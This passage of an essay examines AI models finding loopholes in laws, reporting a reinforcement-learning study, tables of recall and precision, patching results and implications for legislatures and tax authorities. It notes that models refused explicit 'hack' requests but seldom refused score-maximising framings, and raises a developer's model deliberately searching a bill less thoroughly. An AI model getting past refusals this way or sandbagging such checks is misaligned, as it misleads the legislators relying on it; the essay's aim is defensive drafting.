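5. Gemini writes a patch against each loophole that succeeded, and the patch becomes part of the rules for the next round.

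Ten rounds gave 60 plans for each system. The researchers compared the plans with the real amendments, or with the planted loopholes, to see which loopholes Qwen had found. They also tested three other methods that used the same number of plans but no training. One requested all 60 plans at once. Another repeated the request each round with the latest patches included. The third, an evolutionary search, had the model combine and alter its best plans.

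| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated requests with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

After training, the model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that regulators had closed, and 90.85% of its strategies matched a real amendment. A strategy that exploited a real loophole nobody had yet noticed would count as a mistake, so this precision figure understates how often the model found real loopholes if any of its unmatched strategies would have worked. Gemini judged the matches and agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 sampled cases.

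The 53.75% that the same model reached without training is more useful to a drafter. Training added 7.5 points, so the model already had most of the ability, and anyone could have used it by asking 60 times. Fewer requests may be enough, since the first ten strategies already covered 51.56% of the amendments.

Liu and colleagues repeated the training with four other downloadable models, which found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes. All four did slightly worse than Qwen did without training. There are no untrained scores for the four models, so it is unclear how much the training helped them.

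The safeguards that developers build into models did little. A model often refused when the researchers told it to hack the system, but almost never refused when they asked it to maximise a score. Companies will probably make the second kind of request, by asking for the cheapest compliant plan, while a drafter who openly asks for loopholes may be refused. When the researchers asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it recognised only 37% of them as exploitative. It did well when a plan had obvious legal or ethical overtones, and badly when the loophole lay in a procedure or in how two institutions' rules fit together. A legislature should therefore not rely on the model that produced a list of schemes to decide which ones matter.

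### Discovery or memory?

Journalists, academics and users of online forums had written about the historical loopholes before regulators closed them. Language models learn from such writing, so Qwen may have recalled the loopholes instead of working them out.

The airline example supports this suspicion, because travel websites have explained the trick for years. Qwen proposed buying a ticket with a connection in the city the traveller wants to reach, which can be cheaper than a direct ticket, and skipping the last flight. It advised taking only hand luggage, since the airline sends checked bags to the final stop, and not using a frequent-flyer account. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments for that system.

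The researchers point to the order of discovery as a sign that the AI did more than recall known ideas. In the simulation of American drug-patent law, the first patches matched a 2003 reform, the next matched a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed. But we would also expect this order if the AI were working from memory, because lawyers and campaigners had discussed all of these ideas in public.

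The fictional systems are the best check on whether the model can find loopholes it hasn't read about, since nobody has written about loopholes in the rules of an academy of magic. The model found between 51% and 61% of the loopholes planted in these systems, so it does not need to have read about a particular loophole to find it. However, the planted loopholes belong to ten well-known types, such as splitting one entity into several or stopping just below a threshold, and the model may have recognised the type. That is still useful, because tax lawyers work in much the same way and most schemes for avoiding AI laws resemble old tax schemes.

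Training did not help on the fictional systems, where asking for 60 plans at once without training found 60.60% of the planted loopholes and reinforcement learning found 52.10%. The untrained method also did 16 points better on the fictional systems than on the synthetic ones, although the two sets differed only in setting. With so few systems in each group, swings of that size make the 7.5-point gain on the historical set look less impressive.

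Training on real cases may still be worthwhile. When the researchers trained a model only on the historical systems and tested it on the other systems, its best version scored more than 15 points higher than models trained directly on those other systems. They picked the best version after seeing the results, which inflates the figure, but memorized American share-trading rules are unlikely to have helped the model with a system set in an academy of magic.

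The tax experiment gives some evidence that the models weren't simply recalling known strategies. All 36 strategies came from public sources, yet o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced working ones less than a third of the time. But the IRS deliberately omits details when it describes schemes, so there was less to remember. A cleaner test would give a model a statute passed after its training ended, record its predictions, and wait to see what advisers do. Kamin's team did this by hand in 2017, and anyone could do it with Colorado's new law or the Digital Omnibus before the duties they impose begin.

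### Why patching did not converge

If the number of loopholes were limited and each patch removed one, the model would eventually run out of loopholes to find. The researchers tested this by extending training from 10 rounds to 100 on five of the historical systems.

| System | Distinct loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement rules | 46 | 42 | 50 |
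| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The model kept finding loopholes through all 100 rounds. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, it kept using the same trick and reworded it to get around each patch. The researchers attribute this to the patches, many of which banned the visible form of a plan but not its mechanism. The option schemes used to avoid British stamp duty survived a narrow fix in the same way.

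The patches still had some benefit. Scores mostly peaked early and then declined, so later loopholes were worth less. By the last round, no plan complied with the accumulated patches in four of the five systems. That could mean the rules left no loopholes, or that 58 patches had made it nearly impossible to do anything, including what an honest firm would want to do. The experiment did not include honest firms, so it cannot separate these explanations.

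Drafters should fix what a rule measures before banning particular schemes. New York City's hiring law exempts a tool if the recruiter gives its score no more weight than any other factor. If the city responded to sham reviews by requiring recruiters to spend at least a minute on each application, employers could have them leave each page open for a minute. The loophole would remain because the audit duty would still depend on how the recruiter uses the score. Requiring an audit of any tool that scores applicants would close the loophole.

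Heavier penalties did not solve the problem either. Multiplying the simulated penalties by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole but left recall about the same, since a plan that breaks no rule triggers no penalty. Real law has responses that the simulation lacked, including judges who can read a rule by its purpose and general anti-avoidance rules. The results are therefore closest to what would happen if the law were read purely literally, as it is for a firm that avoids a numerical threshold.

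### Newer tests and official use

Models did worse in a study by Sadler and Sherburn, which *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes. The study used nine puzzles from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil. For each, legal experts took a real law and introduced a small change that created a serious flaw, for example by shifting the scope of a definition. Of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none found the flaw more than 10% of the time, and all six failed on four of the puzzles. The models had no internet access or other tools, and Diakopoulos expects that they would do much better with such tools. The puzzles are closer to a drafter's real task than the simulations are, because they have nothing like a scoring system to show what there is to gain.

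These results are a poor guide to what the best models can do in December 2026. The tax tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues did not train any of the strongest commercial models. The most recent evidence is in *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026), which quotes researchers who used language models to find "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" in German law that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded before. They published only those they thought would cause no serious harm. They also observed that courts defeat most such exploits through interpretation, so each find is best treated as a possible loophole until a court has considered it.

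Government use of AI to find loopholes in draft laws is harder to see. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to IRS researchers. The TUM Legal Tech Group at the Technical University of Munich, which works with German ministries, has a project on AI support for drafting tax law. The IRS uses AI for hundreds of purposes and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). But tax authorities have mainly used AI to look for patterns in tax returns, which reveals a scheme only after people have used it.

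So far, Congress has seen AI introduce drafting errors more than find them. In August 2026, the Swedish news site Realtid summarised a Politico report on the problem in *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel* (Staunstrup, 2026). Congressional staff told Politico that AI-generated text was entering bills at a growing pace. The lawyers who turn policy ideas into statutory language now spend longer correcting these drafts than they would need to write their own. They are also the people best placed to notice loopholes, and the corrections leave them less time to look.

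The IRS has a similar problem with public comments. Cohn (2026), in *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules*, reported in July that the agency and the Treasury were receiving an overwhelming number, many of them written by AI. A warning about a loophole is easy to miss among so many comments. The volume could also delay the listing of avoidance schemes, which now requires public comment.

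### Who gains, governments or avoiders?

AI speeds up the search for loopholes for both legislatures and firms, but the legislature has the advantage before the vote, when it has a smaller search to do and can still change the text easily. Once the bill is law, firms have the advantage. PwC's advice on the 2017 minimum tax came six months after enactment. A firm with a good model might now need days, while Congress would still have to pass an amending bill. Faster searching therefore makes it more valuable to check a bill before enactment and less valuable to repair the law afterwards.

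Secrecy helps tax avoiders, because a legislature has to close a gap in public, while an adviser who finds one can sell it quietly to a few clients. In 2022, Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed that taxpayers should have to report any strategy found with AI tools that are not available to the general public, because they were worried about a big accountancy firm using a private tool. The first novel strategy then came from a model that any ChatGPT subscriber could use, so their rule would not cover it. A wider rule would cover nearly all tax advice, since most advisers now use some AI, and an adviser could always claim to have had the idea alone. The hallmarks in Britain's disclosure rules are more practical, because they depend on features of the scheme and not on how someone thought of it.

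Britain's tax authority, HMRC, also expects to gain powers in 2027 to inspect the software and automated processes behind the figures on a tax return, according to *HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations* (Ingham, 2026). These powers would help where software carries out a scheme, but probably less where an adviser used a chatbot to invent one and then filled in the return by hand.

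Access to good models may matter most, because the loopholes that remain after a check depend on the model used. Suppose a bill has 20 loopholes, and the drafters' model finds 12, which they close. An avoider who uses the same model in the same way will mostly find the same 12, which are now closed. An avoider with an equally good but unrelated model would find about five of the remaining eight. One with a better model, which finds 16 of the original 20, including the drafters' 12, would find four of the eight. A legislature therefore needs to check bills with whatever models its opponents are likely to use, even if none is perfect, and using several models is safer than using one.

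Blair-Stanek and colleagues expected tax advisers to have more computing power than the IRS or academics. The gap is wider for AI laws, because the companies with the most to gain from a loophole build the best models and can use them before anyone else. A legislature that wants to search its bill for loopholes with a strong model may have to rent one from a company that the bill would regulate. There is no evidence that a developer has ever made its model search such a bill less thoroughly, but people outside the company could not easily tell if one did.

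Drafters can check for this by planting flaws, as in the legal puzzles. A lawyer inserts, say, ten known loopholes into copies of the bill. If the model finds eight of them, it may find about 80% of the real ones, or somewhat fewer if the planted ones are easier to spot. A model that finds flaws planted in an unrelated tax bill but misses similar ones in an AI bill deserves suspicion.

When both teams are language models, planted flaws are also a better guide to the number of unfound schemes than the two-team estimate. The models have read much the same material and will tend to find the same schemes, so the two-team estimate will be too low. Pairing a human team with a model gives a more accurate estimate.
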